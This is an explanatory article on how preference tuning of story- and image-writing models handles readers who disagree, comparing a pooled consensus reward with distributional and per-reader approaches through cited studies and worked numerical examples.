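# Training creative models for a consensus reader or for a distribution of readers

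## How creative models learn from readers' judgments

A creative model is a program that writes stories or poems, or makes images, in response to a short request called a prompt. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of existing text or pictures, until it can produce more of the same kind. Then, in preference tuning, people compare samples of the model's output and say which they like better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more output like the samples they chose.

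People disagree about art, so a tuning procedure has to handle conflicting judgments. It can optimize for a consensus reader, the single imaginary reader whose taste best fits everyone's pooled judgments. Or it can take account of the distribution of readers, which is the population with its different tastes, each weighted by how common it is. Here, a reader is anyone who reads, views or hears a work and judges it, and a rater is a reader whose judgments are used in training.

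### From comparisons to a score

Creative models usually learn from readers' judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI ran an early test of the method on prose style. They had a version of the language model GPT-2 continue short book excerpts for 24 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Raters saw four continuations and picked the most positive in tone for one task and the most vividly descriptive for another. After tuning on only 5,000 choices, the model produced continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time on tone and 86% on description. A model tuned on 20,000 choices did barely better.

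The raters chose between texts instead of scoring them because Ziegler and colleagues had found in early experiments that people could not draw fine distinctions consistently when they had to give a number. In most later work, raters still choose, but between two outputs instead of four.

A few thousand choices do not go far by themselves. The training run in that experiment went through two million samples of text, far more than anyone would pay raters to read. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. It often starts as a copy of the generator with a new final layer that produces the number. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores and choices hang together, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952.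 For two outputs A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), it reads:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring output 73%, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. Each recorded choice then contributes a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

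The loss is 0.13 when the chosen output scores two points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points below. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every output for a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a score shows only whether a story should beat another story, not whether it is good. Split votes produce small gaps between scores. If raters choose A over B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater wavered or 60 raters firmly wanted A and 40 firmly wanted B.

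### From the score to the generator

The developers then use the reward model to train the generator, or policy. The policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. It produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

This goes wrong if left unchecked, because the comparisons cover only certain kinds of output and the scores for anything else are guesswork. Zhao gives the example of length. Raters often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave something out, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality and the policy learns to pad. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias in a reward model for fiction. The training data were pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post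 stories in answer to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The story with more votes was the longer one in 65% of pairs, and a reward model trained without correcting for this strongly favoured the longer story in most cases.

Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the model they started with. Write p(y) for the probability of an output y under the starting model and q(y) for its probability under the policy. Training then maximises

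average of r(y) − λ · average of log(q(y) / p(y))

where both averages run over outputs that the policy produces. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Notation varies: Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write β for this weight, while Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write β for its inverse.

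The penalty keeps the policy near outputs for which the reward model has some training data. Rafailov and colleagues note that it also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In the GPT-2 experiment, the raters judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one output to another can gain nothing, which means that r(y) − λ · log(q(y)/p(y)) has the same value for every output. Solving for q gives

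q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a story a conventional ending 90% of the time and a strange one 10% of the time, and the strange ending scores one point higher. With λ = 1 the tuned model writes the strange ending 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25 it does so 86% of the time. A large λ leaves the model nearly as it was, and as λ shrinks towards zero the output concentrates on whatever scores highest. Halpern and colleagues draw the consequence that an error in the scores which looks minor can become a large one in the output. (Nobody can list all possible stories, so actual training only approximates the formula.)

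Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the same formula for the reward, which equals λ · log(q(y)/p(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the two outputs answer the same prompt. DPO substitutes the log-ratio term for the score in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so any effects of that assumption on readers who disagree remain.

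### Readers as the only standard

Preference tuning also works on assistants that answer factual questions, but people can often look up whether those answers are right. In mathematics and programming, a machine can check them. Creative writing lacks ground-truth answers of this kind, which is why *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) calls designing a reward for it challenging. Fein and colleagues explain that such answers don't exist because two authors can respond to one prompt with different but equally valid stories. Readers' judgments are then the only standard, so it matters a good deal whose judgments developers use and how they collect them.

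Readers' judgments often come second-hand. Fein and colleagues, for example, built 43,827 training pairs from Reddit votes. They counted a story as preferred if it had clearly more upvotes than the other story in the pair despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. Their best Bradley-Terry reward model agreed with the votes on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge. They then had two OpenAI models write new stories for 40 prompts, used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt, and showed these to 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain. The crowd-workers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41% of the time.

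That is a modest margin between a best and a worst. Fein and colleagues attribute the shortfall to thin training signals, which richer feedback might fix, and they may well be partly right. But if the crowd-workers liked different stories, no single score could have agreed with all of them, and we can't separate the two explanations from the percentages alone. They acknowledge that the votes came from Reddit, whose users lean male, educated and middle-aged, and that the data reflect the consensus of those groups.

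*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relies even less on individual readers' judgments. About 6,000 of its roughly 100,000 story pairs are ranked by how many people read each story on the Chinese site Douban. About 30,000 more pair a human author's story with a language model's rewrite of it. The team assumed that the human version was better and checked this assumption on 20 samples. In many of the other pairs, a language model picked the better story. The resulting reward model identified the preferred story among four candidates 75.0% of the time on the team's own benchmark, compared with 66.3% for the best existing model they tested. The preferred story in that benchmark is usually the one that won a majority vote of four language models and then passed a human check, so the 75.0% measures agreement with a consensus.

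*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tried to measure how much of a reward model's skill concerns taste, using 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length. Standard reward models picked the human annotators' preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, which suggests that they had mostly learned to spot errors. Models that write out their reasoning before they score reached 81.8%, so the annotators' choices were not random. But reasoning may not be the remedy, since Fein and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the Reddit stories from 78% to 72%.

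As Halpern and colleagues describe it, RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That assumption is reasonable for labeling photographs of birds, where a dissenting rater has probably made a mistake and a majority vote removes it, but it is doubtful for creative work. Ziegler and his co-authors shared an understanding of their own task and tried to rate consistently, yet on the tone comparisons they picked the same continuation out of four only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in two general datasets and attributed most of them to individual preferences rather than rater error.

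Tastes converge to some extent, so the consensus reader is an abstraction with some basis in fact. Fein and colleagues cite studies in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose, and they note that graduate writing programmes assign strikingly similar reading lists.

Distinguishing a reader's inconsistency from a difference in taste between readers requires a record of who made each judgment. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A reader who reverses his choice a week later is inconsistent, while two readers who stick to opposite choices have different tastes. The standard training set cannot show the difference because it records the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected one, but not the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity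 "hidden context", meaning information that affected the judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive.

### Two stories and their readers

A small invented case makes the difficulty exact. Two stories, P and S, answer the same prompt, and readers rate them out of ten.

| Readers | Share of readers | Story P | Story S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admirers of P | 40% | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 60% | 2 | 5 |
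| Mean rating | | 5.2 | 5 |

P is a polarizing work, which some readers value highly and others dislike. Its mean rating is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, higher than the 5 that everyone gives S, yet 60% of readers prefer S. A developer who has recorded every reader's judgment correctly will therefore rank P first by averaging ratings, but S first by counting votes between the two stories. P's admirers are minority readers in the sense that matters for creative work, because their taste in this kind of story differs from the majority's, whatever their age, sex or nationality.

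Both ways of counting have flaws. Taking the mean treats a 10 from one reader as equal to a 10 from another, and people are unreliable at giving numerical scores. A vote doesn't measure how strongly readers prefer a work. An admirer gains five points by getting P instead of S and any other reader loses three, but each casts one vote. Readers also sometimes pick the work they value less. If a reader values two works at u(A) and u(B), the probability of picking A is σ(β · (u(A) − u(B))), where β is the choice sharpness and a high β means few such mistakes. At β = 1, an admirer picks P over S 99% of the time and another reader picks S over P 95% of the time, so the vote stays close to 60 to 40.

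Developers have four main options for readers like these. A pooled reward model is one Bradley-Terry model fitted to all raters' comparisons with no record of who made them, so P and S get one score each. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the order of these scores follows a voting rule called the Borda count. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each story, which should be wide for P and narrow for S. Reward heads are several scoring outputs on one shared model, each fitted to a different group of readers, so P can score high on one and low on another. Steerable generation defers the decision until someone requests a story, then adapts the output to a taste that the reader states or the product has on record.

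## Finding out how far readers disagree, and recording who judged what

Modelling a distribution of readers is worthwhile only if readers' tastes differ and stay fairly steady. If readers disagree only because their own judgments waver, a single score fitted to everyone's pooled judgments serves them as well as a more elaborate model could. To find out which is the case, a developer needs several readers' judgments of the same works and a record of who made each judgment.

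### Two kinds of reader in five datasets

Studies that set machine-written fiction against human fiction have reached opposite results, and Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that differences between the readers were the reason. They took five public datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in all. In four of them, readers favoured the machine's text at very different rates:

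| Dataset | Human texts | Machine texts | Readers | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | Film synopses from public databases | BART-large, a small language model | 68 business students | 57.59% |
| Confederacy | 5 comic stories | 60 stories by 12 models | 10 creative-writing students | 22.95% |
| Pron vs Prompt | Synopses of imaginary films by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13.12% |
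| TTCW | 12 stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.16% |

The fifth dataset, HANNA, consists of 1,056 stories rated by crowd-workers. All but 96 came from story generators of the GPT-2 era.

Marco and colleagues described each story by 17 measurable features. Some concern the prose, such as average sentence length, how deeply clauses are nested, variety of vocabulary and the number of long words. Others concern the links between neighbouring sentences, the spread of topics, the number of different rhetorical devices, the emotional tone and its swings, and how easily a language model could predict the text. The team converted each reader's ratings into pairs of texts, recording which text the reader had rated higher and how the two differed on every feature.

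They then trained a separate random forest for every reader. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features. It predicts which text the reader will prefer by combining the trees' predictions. Features that contribute more to the sorting get larger weights, so each reader has a list of 17 weights.

A standard clustering algorithm sorted these lists into two groups without any information about the readers' backgrounds. The business students and crowd-workers fell mostly into one group, the critics and professional writers fell mostly into the other, and the creative-writing students were spread over both. In the mainly lay group, choices depended most on syntax, vocabulary and readability, and the texts these readers liked tended to combine long, elaborate sentences with few long words. In the mainly expert group, choices depended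 more on the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. The stories experts favoured were less cheerful and moved more between moods.

This is good evidence that readers' choices follow patterns, but weaker evidence that the patterns come from the readers rather than the texts, because each group judged different texts. A forest can only give weight to a feature that varies among the texts its reader saw. The business students read synopses of about 80 words, which leave little room for a range of topics or rhetorical devices, while the stories in TTCW were 1,000 to 2,400 words long. If the business students had read those stories, their patterns might have looked more like those of critics.

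The preference rates need the same caution, because the texts being compared differed so much. A film synopsis from a public database is easier to beat than writing from *The New Yorker*. In the Confederacy data, the students gave GPT-4 higher marks than the human stories on most dimensions, but eleven other models lowered the machines' overall rate. HANNA's crowd-workers, also lay readers, rated the human stories above the machines' on every criterion, so lay readers do not prefer machine text in general.

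The forests also rest on uneven amounts of evidence, since each expert in the Pron data rated 120 synopses while each creative-writing student rated only 13 stories. A feature's importance doesn't show whether it raised or lowered ratings, so Marco and colleagues had to infer what readers liked from the average features of the texts they favoured. The newest models in the collection, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, date from 2023.

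### Experts and lay readers on the same texts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, removed the main confusion by giving expert and lay readers the same pairs of excerpts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The lay readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. The experts and several language models wrote the excerpts, each of which was up to 450 words long and imitated one of 50 celebrated authors.

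In one condition GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from a prompt with 20 sample passages. In the other, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of a single author, and repeated this for 30 authors. Readers then saw a human excerpt and a machine excerpt, without being told which was which, and picked the one they thought better written. (Experts never judged their own work.)

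*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports results by majority vote, with three experts and five lay readers judging each pair. Its lay panel was smaller, with 131 readers. When the models worked from a prompt, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and the lay readers in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred it in 37.8% of pairs and the lay readers in 31.1%. The gap between the groups shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 90 pairs.

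But the gap between expert and lay readers had not closed. A majority vote turns five opinions into one and discards the margin. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept every judgment separate and had about 20 lay readers for each pair. They estimate that an expert picks the fine-tuned model's excerpt 58% of the time and a lay reader 70%, a difference well beyond chance. The two papers evidently share their 28 experts, so they amount to one experiment analysed twice, and the analysis that keeps judgments separate is the better guide to how far experts and lay readers disagree.

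Part of the original gap seems to have come from the experts' dislike of machine mannerisms. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. The more machine-like Pangram rated an excerpt from a prompted model, the less often experts chose it, but lay readers were no less likely to choose it. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of machine writing, and Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts. Clichés explained about a sixth of the experts' aversion to machine-like excerpts before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

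The remaining disagreement looks more like a difference in taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked all judges to explain their choices in a few sentences. Lay readers mostly praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how a particular image served the theme. This broadly fits the two clusters that Marco and colleagues found, although their lay readers favoured longer sentences. The experts also differed among themselves. One later admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having passed over something more unusual.

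The lay readers disagreed with one another far more than the experts did. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, kappa among the experts was 0.41 with the prompted models and 0.67 with the fine-tuned ones. Among the lay readers it was 0.08 and 0.12, so two of them picked the same excerpt only a little more than half the time.

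The researchers explain the same weak agreement in two ways. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the lay judges inconsistent and take this as a reason to recruit experts for such tasks. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute it to diverse tastes. A developer who accepts the first explanation will hire experts and train for a consensus, while the second is a reason to model a distribution. Kappa can't distinguish between the two explanations, because careless readers and readers with firm but opposite tastes both lower it.

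Hiring experts would not remove disagreement. *TTCW* asks experts 14 yes-or-no questions about each story's creativity. Their agreement on those questions, measured by kappa, averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, according to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey also notes that three language models' answers to the same questions had almost no correlation with the experts', so a developer can't simply replace the readers with a model.

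Other recent studies support the lay side of the comparison but have no matching panel of experts. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three published stories with three written with ChatGPT. Readers judged the ChatGPT stories better and more absorbing, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*, but they also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a human had written. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that, in a related test, participants who claimed a literary background were worse than others at identifying the human author. That test measured detection rather than taste, and a self-declared background is a much looser standard than an MFA.

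A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the machine passages for a *New York Times* quiz. More than 86,000 readers took part, and SmarterX, a company that publishes AI news, reports that 54% preferred the machine's passages to ones by Cormac McCarthy, Hilary Mantel and others. Critics objected that a few sentences taken from a book do not test literature. They have a point, and the experiment with MFA writers has a milder form of the same weakness, since 450 words can show a style but not a plot. The 54% also combines all readers, so it could come from a population that is nearly indifferent or from one split into two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

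### What knowing the reader is worth

A bare percentage leaves that question open, but a short argument shows how much depends on the answer. It comes from Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Take two outputs and let z be the chance that a particular reader prefers the first. A developer who must give everyone the same output will do best by choosing the one with the higher average support, and the share of readers who get what they prefer is then max(mean z, 1 − mean z). A developer who knows the reader before choosing can follow that reader's own leaning each time, and the share becomes the mean of max(z, 1 − z). The second is never smaller:

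mean of max(z, 1 − z) ≥ max(mean z, 1 − mean z)

The reason is that max(z, 1 − z) equals ½ plus the distance of z from ½. The gain from knowing the reader is therefore

gain = mean of |z − ½| − |mean z − ½|

The first term counts every reader's leaning in full, while in the second, leanings in opposite directions cancel. If all readers lean the same way, even if some lean more strongly than others, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

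If readers never slip when choosing between the stories P and S from the previous section, then z, the chance of preferring P, is 1 for the 40% who admire it and 0 for the rest. The mean of z is 0.4, so giving everyone the same story pleases at most 60% of readers, while choosing a story for each reader pleases 100%. Assigning the stories at random in proportion to their support is worse than either, because each story then reaches only some of the readers who prefer it, and 52% are pleased on average (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). With the occasional slips that a choice sharpness of 1 produces, one story for everyone pleases about 57% and a choice for each reader pleases about 97%.

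Suppose instead that every reader picks P 40% of the time. The developer sees the same 60–40 split, but knowing the reader gains nothing because all readers behave the same way. A 60–40 split is therefore compatible with any gain between 0 and 40 points.

Asking people to judge the same pair again some weeks later would help show whether they waver or have firm tastes. If everyone wavered independently in this way, they would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time, while readers with firm tastes would nearly always repeat it. A second judgment made too soon is weaker evidence, since people may remember what they chose.

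The inequality gives an upper limit on the benefit, because it assumes that the developer knows each reader's leaning exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from a few judgments. The inequality also does not account for how strongly readers prefer one output to the other.

### Labels and unusual outputs

To make such estimates possible, Barreto and colleagues ask developers to add only an anonymous rater identifier to the usual training record. An arbitrary number is enough if it stays the same across all of one person's judgments. They point out that this is easy to provide because whoever collects the judgments already has the information. A developer who discards it can't recover it later from the choices alone.

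It also helps to record what the raters believed about the author. Sears and Weisberg's readers changed their ratings when they thought a human had written the story. If only some raters see an authorship label, it will create differences in the ratings that look like differences in taste.

The choice of outputs matters as much as the choice of raters. If a developer compares S only with similarly agreeable stories, P's admirers may make the same choices as everyone else, and the readers will appear to have one taste. A preference for strange endings can show up only if some of the pairs include a strange ending.

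Drawing several answers from the same model rarely gives raters enough variety to reveal how they differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied considerably more than the responses of 21 language models did. When the team instead prompted for sets of answers that deliberately differed from one another, reward models learned the diverging preferences better. For fiction, a developer could prompt for different endings, narrators or prose styles, and add human-written stories of a kind that the model seldom produces.

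### Many raters or many judgments from each

A developer with money for 10,000 judgments could buy one each from 10,000 people or 100 each from 100 people. Barreto and colleagues worked out what the choice does to the accuracy of the result. They consider a reward model's average loss on the collected judgments and ask how far it can lie from the average loss over the whole population. With m raters who each give n judgments, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

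(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W measures how much the loss varies, on average, between judgments by the same rater, and B measures how much raters' average losses differ. More judgments per rater make W/n smaller but do not change B. Only more raters reduce the contribution of B, because the hundredth judgment from one person still reflects that person's taste.

In an invented example, W and B are both 0.1, on the authors' loss scale of 0 to 1, and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 raters giving one judgment each, the bound is about 0.012. With 100 raters giving 100 judgments each, it is about 0.100, and more judgments from the same raters could lower it only to 0.099. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is therefore lowest when each one comes from a different rater.

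Barreto and colleagues assume that the raters are a random sample of the readers the developer wants to serve. Ten thousand users of one fiction forum would give a precise picture of that forum, but not necessarily of other readers. Recruiting also costs money, so they treat one judgment per rater as a guide to the trade-off rather than a rule.

The advice conflicts with the aim of learning individual tastes. If every rater gives only one judgment, nobody can tell a firm taste from a slip or see which of a reader's likes go together. In simulations, the reward model that Barreto and colleagues propose needed 10 to 30 judgments to adapt to a new reader, which gives a rough idea of how many are required. They also show that when all readers agree, a model that distinguishes between them has no advantage over an ordinary one and generally needs more data.

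The developer could split the budget of 10,000 judgments, getting 4,000 from 4,000 people who judge one pair each and 6,000 from another 200 people who judge 30 pairs each. The large group shows how common each leaning is, and the small group shows which leanings occur together in one person. It makes sense to give both groups some of the same pairs, so that the developer can match the small group's patterns to the large group. It also makes sense to show the small group a few pairs twice.

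### What existing datasets record

Two large public datasets contain this kind of record, but both cover general conversation with chatbots. The first, PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models, with an average of between five and six conversations per person. Each rating links to the participant's profile, which includes demographic details and their own account of what a good answer should be like. The second, Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues), contains almost 200,000 comparisons, made by annotators in five countries, between answers selected to differ in the way described above.

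Both datasets let a developer follow one person across several judgments, but they contain much less information about taste in stories. For example, a participant's age and country do not show whether that person likes unreliable narrators.

Neither of the best-known preference sets for creative writing shows which readers preferred which texts. *LitBench* relies on Reddit votes, and Reddit does not reveal who cast them, so nobody can check whether the readers who liked one strange story also liked another. WritingPreferenceBench, the set of English and Chinese pairs used in *Beyond Correctness*, has human annotators but marks only one text in each pair as preferred, so it does not show when an annotator preferred the other.

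Smaller studies come closer to what is needed. The datasets that Marco and colleagues used record each reader's ratings separately, so they could fit a forest to every reader. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 5,460 judgments of writing quality, an average of about 26 from each expert and 9 from each lay reader. The experts' average falls within the range that sufficed in the simulations of Barreto and colleagues, but there were only 28 experts, and the lay readers, whose tastes seem to vary more, gave fewer judgments each.

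## What a pooled reward model does with a work that divides readers

If comparisons don't identify the raters, a developer can fit only one score to each output. In the first section's example, 40% of readers rate story P 10 and the other 60% rate it 2, while all readers rate story S 5. At a choice sharpness of β = 1 per rating point, admirers of P pick it 99.3% of the time and other readers pick it 4.7% of the time, so P wins 0.4 × 99.3% + 0.6 × 4.7% = 42.6% of the comparisons. To match this percentage, the pooled model scores S higher than P by ln(0.574/0.426), or about 0.30. P therefore gets the lower score even though its mean rating is higher, at 5.2 against 5.

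### Why the scores follow the Borda count

By the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons and free to give each output any score ranks any number of outputs by Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average share of wins against the other outputs it is compared with.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, every output y satisfies

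average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of readers who prefer y to z

where z runs over the outputs in the pool. If the left side were smaller, raising r(y) a little would reduce the loss. The right side is the Borda count. The left side rises with r(y), and all outputs face the same pool, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

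How strongly readers feel has little effect on this calculation. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if readers make no mistakes when comparing outputs, an output's Borda count is its average percentile across readers' individual rankings. An admirer who rates P 10 ranks it first, and so would a reader who rated it 6 and everything else lower.

Readers' mistakes restore some information about the strength of their preferences, because readers make fewer mistakes when the gap in value between two stories is large. At β = 0.1, an admirer picks P 62% of the time and another reader picks it 43% of the time, so P wins 50.4% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. A developer would need about 50,000 comparisons to tell that share from an even split. P keeps its lead only while β is below about 0.31. At that threshold, admirers pick the wrong story 18% of the time and other readers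 do so nearly 29% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank outputs by mean value when ratings vary around the mean in the same way for every output and each reader's deviation on one output is independent of their deviation on another. Most ordinary kinds of noise meet these conditions. P and S fail the first, because opinions of P vary widely and opinions of S don't vary at all.

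No better way of fitting the same data would solve the problem in general. Suppose that P's admirers had rated it 6 instead of 10. Its mean would be 3.6, well below that of S, but readers who always choose the work they rate higher would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that turns anonymous comparisons into scores, there is some population whose mean values it ranks wrongly. They propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores for each output.

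The mean is also a debatable target. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, defend weighted sums of individual values with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If a group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of such a sum. The theorem doesn't supply the weights or make one reader's 10 comparable with another's. Halpern and colleagues mention an alternative that multiplies readers' values and so favours broad approval. By that measure S ranks first, with a geometric mean rating of 5 against 3.8 for P. Ranking S first is therefore defensible, but a pooled model does not reach that ranking by applying either standard.

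### The other works in the pool

The other works raters see can reverse the order of P and S. Suppose raters never make mistakes, and they compare the two stories with each other and with three other works on which everyone agrees.

| Everyone's rating of the three other works | Borda count of S | Borda count of P | Borda count of each other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

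P's count is 0.40 in both pools because its admirers rank it first and all other readers rank it last. S beats P 60% of the time, beats every work rated 4 and loses to every work rated 6. In the weaker pool, P does no better than works whose mean rating is 1.2 points lower. In the stronger pool, P outranks S, although no reader's opinion of either story has changed. With slips at β = 1, the counts are closer together (0.69 for S and 0.46 for P in the weaker pool, 0.35 and 0.41 in the stronger one), but the order in each pool is the same.

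Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland outputs over distinctive ones that arouse both strong support and strong opposition. In this example, the safe story ranks above the polarizing one when it is better than most of its rivals, but falls below it when the rivals are strong and the safe story is merely acceptable.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that the best-fitting reward depends on which generator produced the compared outputs. A score implicitly compares an output with everything else in the training data. Developers often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and tuning the generator. Munos and colleagues argue that they must relearn the reward each time because the generator's output has changed. For example, a safe story that beat most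 drafts in the first round may lose to most of the drafts produced in the third.

Adding paraphrases to the pool can also change the result. When P and S are pooled with one work that everyone rates 4 and one that everyone rates 6, the Borda counts are 0.53 for S and 0.40 for P. Adding two close paraphrases of the work rated 6 lowers S to 0.32, below P. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so the number of copies in a pool can depend on chance in sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to outputs with close neighbours. This keeps the scores stable, but someone still has to define closeness, which is hard for cases such as two stories with the same plot and different narrators.

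Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of pairwise majorities they win. P loses 60 to 40 to every other work in both pools, so it comes last in both. The majority vote discards the 40% of votes for P, which had kept it ahead of S in the stronger pool.

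Another weakness is that raters can gain from lying. In the weaker pool, P's admirers could claim to prefer the three dull works to S, which would cut S's Borda count from 0.90 to 0.60. The lie would also lift the dull works above P, so the admirers would have to weigh the two effects. Crowd-workers have little reason to lie, but users who know that their votes shape a product might.

This analysis assumes the ideal case, in which each output gets its own score. A real reward model scores every output with the same network, so changing its parameters to fit one comparison also changes its scores for other outputs. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such a model can violate even unanimity, giving the lower score to an output that every rater prefers. P and S could therefore receive scores that no voting rule would justify.

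### From a small deficit to near-disappearance

A deficit of 0.30 looks harmless, but tuning can magnify it. From a starting model that writes P and S equally often, the formula for the best policy gives

q(P) / q(S) = exp(−0.30/λ)

When the weight of the KL penalty, λ, is 1, P makes up 42.6% of the output. Its share falls to 23% at λ = 0.25 and 4.8% at λ = 0.1. As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the output's average rating rises from 3.7 to 4.9 among P's opponents and falls from 7.1 to 5.2 among its admirers. The average over all readers barely moves, from 5.09 to 5.01, so a developer who monitors only that number would hardly notice these changes.

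In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in which tuning virtually eliminates the outputs a minority prefers, which they call preference collapse. They argue that this can happen even with a perfect reward model, because the KL penalty ties the result to the starting model. If that model wrote P 10% of the time, tuning at λ = 1 would reduce that share to 7.6%, even though P wins 42.6% of comparisons.

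Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Training maximises

average of r(y) − average of log q(y)

which has the solution q(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The starting model has dropped out. With two outputs, q(P) is σ(r(P) − r(S)), exactly the share of comparisons that P wins, so the policy writes P 42.6% of the time wherever it began. But without the KL penalty, nothing in this objective keeps the text fluent. The starting model's habits include grammar as well as a bias towards conventional endings, and Xiao and colleagues developed a conditional variant of the method to make it usable for natural language.

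Matching is not obviously an improvement for someone who reads a single output, since handing out P and S in proportion to their support pleases fewer readers than giving everyone S. It helps more when a reader can ask again. A policy that writes P 42.6% of the time has an 89% chance of producing it at least once in four independent attempts, compared with 18% for a policy that writes it 4.8% of the time. An admirer of P could get the story from the first policy by asking repeatedly, but would probably give up on the second.

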